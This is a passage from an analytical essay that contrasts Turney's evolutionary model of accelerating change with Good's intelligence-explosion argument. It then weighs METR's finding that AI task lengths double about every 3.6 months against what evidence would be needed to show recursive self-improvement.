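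### From evolution to machines that redesign themselves

Turney does not extend his discussion of evolution to self-improving machines in either paper. In 2018 he counted machines as units of culture, but in his examples people design them. His list of transitions ends with information technology, and he does not predict another.

Turney's *Artificial Life* page lists four publications on self-replicating machines from 2002 to 2006, all written with Robert Ewaschuk and the first two also with Arnold Smith. One is about using self-replication in manufacturing. Perfect copying does not improve a machine, however, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each machine to design a better one.

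Someone else could try to extend the 2000 model to machines that redesign themselves, and parts of it would carry over. Software can grow without a fixed limit, as the strings do. Competition between companies could supply a target that keeps moving. The model also includes a little self-modification, since each organism carries the number that controls how its own string mutates.

That number went down, however, and when the goal stayed fixed it went to zero. This is only weak evidence that a system selected for its present performance tends to lose its ability to change. Mutation in the model is blind, so the only way to avoid harmful changes is to make fewer changes of any kind. An engineer, or a machine doing an engineer's job, can test a change and discard it if it fails.

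Independence is harder to carry over to software. In the model, changing one bit never affects the value of another, but changing one part of a program often breaks something elsewhere. Engineers divide programs into modules to limit this, but they can't eliminate it. Turney listed the absence of such dependence and of competing species among the model's limitations. He also said he did not intend the model as a superior method of optimisation.

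Good's argument and Turney's model differ most in what drives the process. In Good's argument, the machines drive it themselves, because a better machine is a better designer, and this would hold even if nothing else in the world changed. In Turney's model, the pressure comes from outside the organisms. An organism with a million trait bits has more ways to adapt than one with ten, but each child still gains at most one bit, and the program that picks the parents and makes the children never improves. The model therefore has accelerating change, in Turney's sense of faster adaptation, without recursive self-improvement. People who argue for the Singularity from long-run trends need a separate argument for self-improvement.

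### A fast trend in AI

The same gap appears in current evidence about AI. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year.

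That is much faster than the growth in computing that Turney cited in 2018. The world's computing capacity per person grew by 58 percent a year between 1986 and 2007, doubling about every 18 months and increasing about 15,000-fold overall. Engineers used computers to design the next generation throughout those years, so there was some feedback. But people still ran the process and companies kept spending more on it, and the growth figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

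METR's figure has the same limitation. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and hires more researchers every year, and its models improve on a steady exponential curve, that curve could look the same whether the models did half of the research or none of it. Showing recursive self-improvement would require comparing progress with and without the models' help while keeping staff and computing power the same. It would also require showing that the gains from each round were large enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. If the gains more than offset it, the doubling time should keep getting shorter even without extra money or people, so a constant doubling time, however short, does not show such gains.

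METR's result is still more relevant to self-improvement than a trend in computer hardware would be, because it concerns abilities that AI research uses. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is direct evidence that machines can do some of the work required for the second step of Nielsen's chain, but it does not measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.
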